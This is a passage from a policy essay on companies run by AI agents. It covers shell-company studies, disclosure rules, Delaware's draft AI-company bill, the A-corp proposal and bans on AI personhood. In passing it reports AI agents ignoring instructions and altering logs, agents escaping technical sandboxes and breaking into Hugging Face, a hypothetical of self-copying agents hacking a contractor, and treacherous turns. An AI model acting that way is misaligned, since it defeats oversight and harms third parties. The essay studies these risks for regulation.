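Official ratings are also a poor guide to what agents do. *Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues, 2017) compared FATF's ratings of national laws with the replies of 1,639 agents in 176 countries. A country's rating on ownership transparency explained less than 4 percent of the variation in agents' behavior. Agents in tax havens became more careful when an email mentioned international law, but agents elsewhere mostly did not. The study comes from the same research group and roughly the same period as the first experiment, so it is not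 an independent check.

*Signatures for Sale* (Nielson and Sharman, 2022), a report for the World Bank and the United Nations, examined replies to 20,079 approaches to agents and banks. Of the 3,373 replies from providers willing to do business, 43 percent did not ask for photo identification. The report also counts 473 unprompted offers of nominee services, which it gives as 14 percent of those replies. But 75 of the offers came from providers that refused the customer, and excluding them lowers the figure to about 12 percent.

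Most of the offers to provide nominees came from firms that asked for the real owner's photo ID. Such a firm can follow the rules and still keep the owner's name off the public record. An agent in Vanuatu offered a stand-in who would pose as the beneficial owner for about $2,800, plus 0.5 percent of the money passing through the bank account. Hiding the ownership of a hundred companies this way would cost about $280,000 before the percentage charge, compared with $11,000 to form them in Delaware.

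### What happened when two places tightened their rules

In 2014, New Zealand began requiring every company to have a resident director. The change followed an embarrassing case in December 2009, when Thai authorities stopped a plane carrying weapons from North Korea and found that a New Zealand shell company had leased it. The company's only director was a recent immigrant whom a local agent had hired for $15 per signature. When Nielson and Sharman formed a New Zealand company in 2018, foreign nominees were generally unavailable, and local agents refused to act as directors because of the liability.

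They report that criminal use of New Zealand companies seems to have fallen significantly, although the changes affected less than 1 percent of the 550,000 companies on the register. The government also set up a team to investigate suspicious companies, so the director rule may not explain the whole decline. For an AI-run firm, the most relevant result is probably that far fewer agents were willing to sell their signatures as nominees once doing so exposed them to liability.

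Scottish limited partnerships are a better test of what happens to registrations. A limited partnership needs at least two partners, both of which can be companies. In Scotland, unlike in England, it is also a legal person. These features attracted people who wanted a British entity without revealing who was behind it. From June 2017, these partnerships had to report their people with significant control. In April 2018, the British government said that new registrations in the last quarter of 2017 were 80 percent below their peak at the end of 2015.

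That comparison probably overstates the rule's effect, because registrations peaked eighteen months before it came into force. Journalists had also linked these partnerships to a huge bank fraud in Moldova, which may have deterred some founders. But registrations after the change were the lowest in years, so disclosure probably deterred many founders too.

Some of those founders appear to have registered elsewhere. Journalists and campaigners later reported a rise in limited partnerships in Northern Ireland and the Republic of Ireland, which the 2017 rule did not cover. It is unclear how many of these replaced Scottish ones, because the founders of both are hard to identify.

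The fall in Scottish partnerships is a poor guide to how most AI-run firms would respond to disclosure rules, because secrecy was one of the partnerships' main attractions. Ordinary UK companies had been under the same disclosure rule since 2016, and their numbers kept growing. Disclosure seems likely to deter an AI-run firm that has something to hide or no human owner to report, but not the designer.

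Disclosure rules also depend on someone checking what companies report. Nielson and Sharman describe Savaro, a British company linked to the ammonium nitrate that exploded in Beirut's port in 2020. The UK register listed its owner as a woman in Cyprus, who later told journalists that she was acting for someone else.

### Rules that apply where the firm does business

LoPucki concedes that a government can seize property within its territory and set conditions for doing business there. He wrote in 2018 that governments rarely used these powers to regulate the ownership of foreign companies. But since August 2022, the UK has generally required foreign companies that own or buy land there to join a register of overseas entities and name their beneficial owners. An accountant or other regulated firm must verify the information. A company that fails to register commits an offense and usually cannot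 sell or mortgage the land.

Suppose companies A and B own each other, and A, which is registered in Delaware, buys a shop in London. Delaware did not require A to name its members, but the UK would require it to name its beneficial owners. If A had none, it would have to give details of its managing officers instead. The entry would not mention software, but it would show that A had named no human owner. A would still have to provide this information if it moved its registration to Nevada.

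The EU will have a similar rule. Its regulation on beneficial owners, which applies from July 2027, also covers foreign companies that buy land in the EU or win public contracts there.

The American counterpart is weaker. Foreign-formed companies must still report their owners to FinCEN, but a foreign owner can avoid this by forming a US subsidiary. A US company with a large foreign shareholder must file a tax form that identifies the shareholder and reports certain dealings between them, and the penalty for not filing starts at $25,000. However, the form goes to the tax authority rather than to a company register, and it is meant to stop companies from shifting profits abroad.

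A state can apply the same approach to fees. Let h be the cost of forming a company at home, a the cost of forming it elsewhere, and q the cost of registering it back home as a foreign company. Leaving aside annual charges, a founder saves money by going elsewhere if:

a + q < h

Suppose Ohio charged $5,080 to form an LLC, the fee that restored the original number of firms in the earlier example, but only about $100 to register one from another state. The designer could form her company in Wyoming for $100, register it in Ohio and save about $4,880. If Ohio charged out-of-state companies $5,080 too, forming the company in Wyoming would cost her $100 more than forming it in Ohio. California already has a similar rule. Its annual tax of at least $800 also applies to LLCs from other states that do business there.

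This works for a café or a factory but less well for a firm that sells software subscriptions. A firm with no office or employees in Ohio may not need to register there, even if it has thousands of customers there, and the Constitution limits how far Ohio can burden trade between states. If the firm owns nothing in Ohio, the state has nothing there to seize. The state would have to reach the firm through the people and businesses it depends on, such as its human owner, its payment processor or its bank.

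Banks are probably less reliable for this purpose than their legal duties suggest. In *Banking bad?*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) formed real shell companies and used them to ask banks around the world for accounts. Some of the companies showed obvious signs of corruption, terrorism or tax evasion, while others looked harmless. The banks treated the two groups almost alike, and offering the banks more business made little difference. The researchers suggest that bank staff may simply follow routines. If so, an AI-run firm that fits the routine is likely to get an account, and one that doesn't may be refused even if it is harmless.

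Some agents also sell ways around the bank's check. One agent, operating in the United States and the Seychelles, offered Nielson and Sharman ready-made companies with bank accounts and the passwords to them. The bank would have checked the nominee who opened the account and would not know that someone else, or a program, was now using it.

### A single European company

The EU is trying to make it easier to form a company in any member state. On March 18, 2026, the European Commission proposed an optional company form called EU Inc., according to the Council of the EU's *Regulation on the 28th Regime Corporate Legal Framework* (2026). It would exist alongside the 27 national systems. The European Parliament's *28th regime corporate legal framework* describes EU Inc.'s purpose as improving conditions for creating and expanding businesses, especially start-ups.

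The proposal is not yet law. Parliament and the member states' governments must both approve it, and ministers were due to debate it on May 28. In July, Parliament welcomed it in a resolution on tax, which passed by 366 votes to 192, according to the European Parliament's *Feasibility of a 28th tax regime* (2026), but this was not a vote on the proposal itself.

Before the proposal's text appeared, Science|Business' *MEPs back 28th regime proposal, for all companies* reported that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had promised founders could register in any member state within 48 hours, entirely online. Registration would reportedly cost under €100, with no minimum capital. Delaware offers a faster, one-hour service, but the proposal would be a large change for a founder who now needs €25,000 for an ordinary GmbH.

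Online registration doesn't have to weaken identity checks. EU law already lets founders form some companies online with an electronic ID, and a registry can ask them to appear in person if it suspects a false identity. As with the British checks, though, a founder with a genuine ID could presumably use it to form many companies.

EU Inc., a new optional company form, could make escaping strict rules within Europe either easier or less useful. A founder could register in whichever member state checked applications least carefully, then trade in the other 26. But if the company law were the same in every state, she would gain less by choosing one over another, and lawmakers would need to write a rule requiring human control only once. That rule would cover only companies that chose the new form, so founders who disliked the rule could still use a national form.

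## What rules have been proposed for companies run by AI?

Some proposals would create a new legal form for AI-run companies, and others would deny AI systems legal status. The most detailed plan for a new legal form is Delaware's draft bill, which would let an AI agent manage a new type of company. Neither approach would have much effect on an ordinary LLC that a human owns and an AI system runs, because that arrangement requires neither a new legal form nor legal status for the AI system.

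### Delaware's artificial intelligence company

The Delaware General Assembly's *HJR 7* (2025) directed the state's AI Commission to design a regulatory sandbox for AI agents. A regulatory sandbox lets firms test something new under official supervision, often with some rules lifted. This led to the General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft bill from June that would create the artificial intelligence company (AIC). The bill needs a three-fifths vote in each house because it imposes a tax. It awaits the legislature's return in January 2027, according to *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026), a November 30 commentary by the law firm Fasken.

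Delaware's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, announced the plan in July with John Nay, chief executive of Norm Ai, which leads the public-private partnership developing the rules. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) argue in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* that a ban on AI-run companies would probably fail, and that a legal form would give courts "a defined target" for responsibility and damages. Without such a form, they expect the activity to move offshore.

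Norm Ai and Patibanda-Sanchez both have an interest in the plan. Norm Ai sells legal and compliance software for AI agents and has raised more than $140 million (Norm Ai, 2026). Patibanda-Sanchez told the AI Commission in June that a new kind of entity would be "a huge benefit to our state's revenues", according to Spotlight Delaware.

Suppose the designer in Ohio wants to run her subscription business as an AIC. She could not apply in her own name, because applicants must be Delaware entities and the draft's definition of an entity excludes individuals. Her LLC could apply instead:

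1. The LLC submits a test plan, shows that it has enough capital, and swears that it can shut the agent down. It may ask for exemptions from particular state rules.
2. A committee decides, normally within 30 days. Its ten voting members include the Secretary of State, the Attorney General and the Chief Justice. The LLC cannot appeal a refusal.
3. The LLC files a certificate that names it as the AIC's only member, describes the business and states that an AI agent manages it. The company's name must include "AIC" or the full phrase.
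4. The agent runs the business and must document every action in a signed record. Before dealing with a customer, the AIC must disclose who its member is, that the state does not endorse it, when the test will end and where to complain.
5. The test ends within 24 months.

The state would therefore know far more about an AIC than about an ordinary Delaware LLC, whose members it does not record. The draft requires a separate application for each innovation, and each approval authorizes one AIC, so a founder would need the committee's approval for every AIC.

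The draft also lets participants test an innovation only with a "counterparty", which it defines as an entity. Read literally, this would let the designer sell subscriptions to businesses but not to individuals. That may be an oversight, but many small firms would lose most of their market.

### Who would pay for the harm?

An AIC alone would be responsible for its debts, but its member would have to keep it "adequately capitalized". Among other things, its assets would have to exceed its liabilities by more than a minimum set by the Secretary of State, and it would have to hold at least that minimum in cash or similar assets.

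Suppose the minimum is $100,000, and the designer's AIC has $150,000 in cash and $20,000 in debts. It passes, and would still pass after paying her LLC almost $30,000. Then a customer wins a $500,000 judgment against it. To pass again, the AIC would need more than $620,000 in assets, over $470,000 more than it has.

The draft requires the member to make up such a shortfall and lets creditors enforce that duty. Read literally, this means the LLC would owe the AIC the missing $470,000, which would leave little of the promised protection. But another section protects the member from liability for the AIC's acts if the AIC had enough capital at the time, so a court would have to reconcile the two. Even if the duty to add capital prevailed, the LLC would owe the money, not the designer. If the LLC held only $10,000, the customer would probably collect no more than $160,000 in total.

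The member loses its protection if it uses the AIC for fraud or a willful violation of law, or if it allows business that it should have known was outside the AIC's stated purpose. Under the draft, a violation is "willful" if the member knew about it or should have recognized it.

Fraud and many other wrongs also depend on what someone knew or intended. The draft presumes that the agent and the AIC know any fact that the agent can derive from its training, and that the agent intends the foreseeable consequences of its acts. A model trained on much of the internet might therefore count as knowing almost anything published there. Fasken thinks it is unclear how these presumptions would work in practice.

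### Ending a test, and the missing human owner

The Secretary of State, or a designee, could suspend a participant immediately and order its AIC to dissolve on reasonable grounds to suspect a violation, or harm to Delaware residents. The participant could appeal only to the committee, which the Secretary chairs. A creditor could also ask Delaware's Court of Chancery to dissolve an AIC that lacked capital or broke the law. The program would close 30 months after it started.

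Under the draft, an AIC must have a member and would dissolve as soon as it lost that member. One AIC also cannot own another. But if the member is a company, the draft does not require that a human ultimately own it. If companies A and B owned each other, A could apply to own an AIC if it found a human to act as its contact. An AIC could also set up an ordinary LLC, and that LLC could apply to own a second AIC.

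The committee would presumably reject both applications, so its judgment is the main safeguard against AICs with no human owner. That safeguard may be temporary. Patibanda-Sanchez told the AI Commission that the state wants to move the AIC out of the sandbox and into ordinary law if the tests go well.

The draft has two chapters, one for the sandbox and one that is almost a complete company statute. If legislators later removed the sandbox chapter and kept the other, a founder could create an AIC by filing a certificate, which the Secretary would have to accept if it met the formal requirements. The capital requirement and the $1,000 annual tax would then be the main limits on the number of AICs. The capital requirement could be a strong limit, because each AIC must keep its own minimum in cash, so a founder could not reuse the same money for the next company.

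### Objections to the Delaware plan

Law professor David Hoffman called the AIC "a solution in search of a problem", according to WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’*. Christopher Bruner, also a law professor, said the state had no overall plan for the harm such companies might cause. In TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run*, Andrew Baker predicts "an overly generous liability shield" with no good policy reason. Lawrence Cunningham, who directs a corporate governance center at the University of Delaware, told WHYY that the state would be irresponsible to ignore AI-run companies.

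John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the bill's principal drafter, told Spotlight Delaware that the reason to join would be to test an autonomous company with protection from liability. But the designer already has that protection through her LLC, and an AIC would cost more and reveal more. An AIC would appeal mainly to owners who feared a court would hold them responsible for an agent's acts, or who wanted an exemption from a state rule.

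The draft forbids only one line of business, banking, and does not require an AIC to carry liability insurance. Fasken asks whether riskier businesses should need more capital, insurance or a guarantee from a parent company. In Technical.ly's *AIs could soon run businesses*, Nay and law professor Daniel Gervais had earlier suggested that having to stay insured would give an AI manager a reason to obey the law.

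Another weakness is that the agent would write the records that officials use to check its conduct. Fasken points to recent incidents in which AI agents ignored instructions and altered logs, and asks how officials could trust evidence that the agent can influence. A second record outside the agent's control, such as the bank's own list of payments, would help.

Stephanie Hansen, a Delaware state senator, praised the sandbox in 2025 for putting the state ahead of others, according to Delaware News. By September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face, she told WHYY that the risks gave her "a lot of pause". Patrick Callahan, who chairs the state's sandbox subcommittee, replied that those agents had escaped technical sandboxes (sealed computing environments), while Delaware was proposing a legal one. The distinction is correct but does not fully answer her concern,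 because the legal sandbox also depends on technical control. Every applicant must swear that it can switch its agent off.

James Comer, who chairs the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor on October 26 to request documents, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). WHYY's *U.S. House Oversight Committee questions Delaware’s lack of transparency* reports that Comer feared the plan would protect AI investors and let hidden interests lock out competitors. Delaware's Department of State had declined to tell WHYY whether it was paying Norm Ai. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) reports that transparency was still an open question in November.

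### The A-corp

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a company that humans own and AI systems run. The A-corp is meant to help identify who or what caused a harm, which has to be settled before liability. In the paper's example, an AI assistant makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up a home internet connection. The copies consult other companies' AI systems, and one of the agents in the chain breaks into a defense contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist by the time the FBI arrives.

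They distinguish two kinds of identity for AI systems. "Thin" identity links an AI system's act to a human who can be held responsible for it. "Thick" identity identifies a lasting AI actor with stable goals, so that the law can influence that actor directly. They think the law needs both, because an agent may do harm that no human ordered or could have prevented.

Thin identity, the simpler part, would require each A-corp to have identifiable human owners and a unique digital certificate. An AI system would have to present the certificate to sign a contract or spend the A-corp's money, which would make the owners easy to trace. A manager could give its subordinates narrower permissions.

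Certification works well for contracts and payments, where the other side can refuse to deal without a certificate, but less well for wrongs an agent can commit without anyone agreeing to deal with it. The agent that broke into the contractor's network would have had no reason to present a certificate. If providers of computing power had to sell only to certified customers, investigators might still trace the agent through whoever paid for its computing power.

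### Would incentives make A-corps coherent?

Arbel and colleagues rely on property to establish thick identity. AI agents need money and computing power to pursue almost any goal, and they would hold these through A-corps. A manager would share control only with systems whose goals matched its own, because other systems could waste or steal the assets. Managers that shared control with the wrong systems would run out of money. Over time, the surviving A-corps would behave like single actors with stable goals, and fines would deter them.

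The first half of this argument assumes that the manager already has lasting goals. An AI system that finishes its task and stops has little reason to protect next year's budget. The owner may also replace the model every few months. People could then still sue the same A-corp, even though the AI running it kept changing.

Markets also may not eliminate companies whose agents quarrel. They remove companies that lose money, and a company with quarreling agents might survive because its product is good or its owner keeps paying the bills. Agents also don't need shared property to act together. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so without owning a company, so the group that acts may not match the group that an A-corp's certificate covers.

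Even a perfectly coherent A-corp would respond weakly to fines if it had little to lose. Let g be its profit from a risky act, p the chance of harm, D the damage and K its assets. If it cares only about money, it will take the risk when:

g > p × min(D, K)

Suppose the act earns $5,000 and has a 10 percent chance of causing $1 million in damage, for an expected damage of $100,000. An A-corp with $20,000 in capital expects to lose only $2,000, so it goes ahead, while one with $1 million expects to lose the full $100,000 and refrains. The deterrent therefore depends on capital as well as identity, and Delaware's draft is stronger on capital.

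Coherence also carries a risk, because an A-corp whose agents all pursue the same harmful goal would be more dangerous than one whose agents disagree. The article's list of objections includes "treacherous turns", in which an AI system behaves well until it can safely stop doing so, and the gradual loss of human power to AI-run companies.

### AI managers only outside corporations

Rhee (2024), in *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?*, would let AI systems manage LLCs and partnerships but not corporations. He proposes making the AI system itself a legal person once it has self-awareness and its own general intelligence. It could then serve as manager in its own right, as a company can now. Delaware's draft is narrower, treating an AI agent as a "person" only in its role as manager.

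Rhee's distinction between corporations and LLCs follows existing law, which generally requires corporate directors to be human but lets a legal person manage an LLC. He also argues that corporations are more consequential than LLCs and can do more harm to outsiders. His conditions include federal registration and reporting, capital in return for limited liability, and rules for removing AI managers.

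Treating corporations differently from other firms is a poor way to target risk, because an LLC can be as large as a corporation and do the same business. It would be even less effective at limiting the number of AI-run firms, because most companies on state registers are already LLCs. Rhee's proposed federal register would matter more, because a founder could not avoid it by moving to another state.

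### Does a ban on AI personhood reach AI control?

Some states have moved in the opposite direction. Idaho passed a law in 2022 that denies personhood to AI, along with animals and inanimate objects. A 2024 Utah law forbids government bodies from granting or recognizing legal personhood in AI. Ohio's House Bill 469, as introduced in 2025, would go further by declaring AI systems nonsentient, denying them personhood and barring them from owning property or serving as a company's officer, director or manager.

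The Idaho and Utah laws probably do not apply to an AI system that only controls a company, because in Bayern's method the legal person is the LLC, not the program. A Utah judge could enforce the operating agreement without recognizing any rights for the software. The statute's wording gives little support to the possible objection that this indirectly grants personhood.

The Ohio bill would directly prohibit an AIC formed in Ohio, because an AIC's manager must be an AI agent. An ordinary LLC could avoid the prohibition more easily. The designer could name herself as manager and sign an operating agreement that bound her to follow the program, so the AI system would still make the decisions without holding any office. A rule aimed at control would have to require a human to make or review those decisions, and it would raise the same problem of defining "control" as Wyoming's DAO law.

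The internal affairs doctrine might also prevent an Ohio ban from applying to a Delaware AIC that did business in Ohio, unless Ohio wrote an exception into the bill.

These laws make it harder for an AI developer or owner to argue that the software should bear the blame instead of them. That protects victims, but it does not reduce the number of AI-run firms.

### Why LoPucki doubts the remedies

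Legislatures could address the dangers that LoPucki describes by requiring human control of every company, restricting companies' moves between jurisdictions, or demanding better information about who controls a company. A national government could also end the competition between jurisdictions for registrations.

He doubts that the first three could survive that competition, which he thinks pushes company law toward "no meaningful regulation at all". The fourth would end the competition, but he observes that even its harshest critics have stopped calling for that.

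The Delaware plan partly supports his argument. Fasken describes Delaware as under pressure from Texas and Nevada, and warns that other places might copy the AIC for revenue rather than because they need it. But Delaware's first draft is much stricter than its LLC law, and a simple race for fees would not produce stricter rules. If another state offers an AIC with no committee and no capital rule, that will be a better test of his argument.

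### More visible, or easier to create?

Supporters of recognition say that AI-run firms already exist, and that a special legal form would give people harmed by these firms a named entity to sue and some money to claim. Opponents say that it would encourage people to create more of these firms and avoid responsibility for the damage. The table compares how far each proposal would limit new AI-run firms.

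| Proposal | Admission for each firm? | Capital for each firm? | Human owner required? | Reaches firms formed elsewhere? | Likely effect on the founding rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware AIC in the sandbox | Yes, by committee | Yes | No, but a human contact | No | Very few AICs; no effect on LLCs |
| Delaware AIC without the sandbox | No | Yes | No, but a human contact | No | Possibly many AICs, limited mainly by capital |
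| A-corp | Registration | Not a defining feature | Yes | Only with a wider mandate | Small if owners can have many |
| Rhee's noncorporate rule | Federal registration | Yes, for limited liability | The rule concerns managers | Yes, within the US | Small, since most new entities are LLCs |
| Idaho and Utah personhood bans | No | No | No | No | Close to none |
| Ohio's bill | No | No | No | Doubtful | Small, since a human can hold the title |

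The opponents have little reason to fear the sandbox itself, because a founder can create an LLC far more quickly than an AIC. They have more reason to fear a permanent version, which would show founders that the law accepts a company with no human manager. According to Government Technology, Patibanda-Sanchez once said that AI probably could not start an LLC because of the "human touches" in Delaware's rules, and she asked whether the state should allow AI to do so. If Delaware removed those steps as well, AI-run firms would be easier to create.

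The supporters' case for any voluntary form is weak, because the firms that most need watching would be the least likely to choose it. Their offshore argument does not help much, since the designer can already run her business with AI through a Delaware LLC and has no reason to leave. Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary adoption will not be enough and discuss legal mandates.

A mandate would need a test for which firms are AI-run. Delaware's draft defines an AI agent as software that acts "without routine human supervision", but the designer could say that reading her monthly summaries counts as supervision. A legislature could let the courts decide which firms are AI-run and withdraw limited liability from owners who let AI run an unregistered company. Creditors would then have a reason to prove that software ran the company, but only after something had gone wrong.
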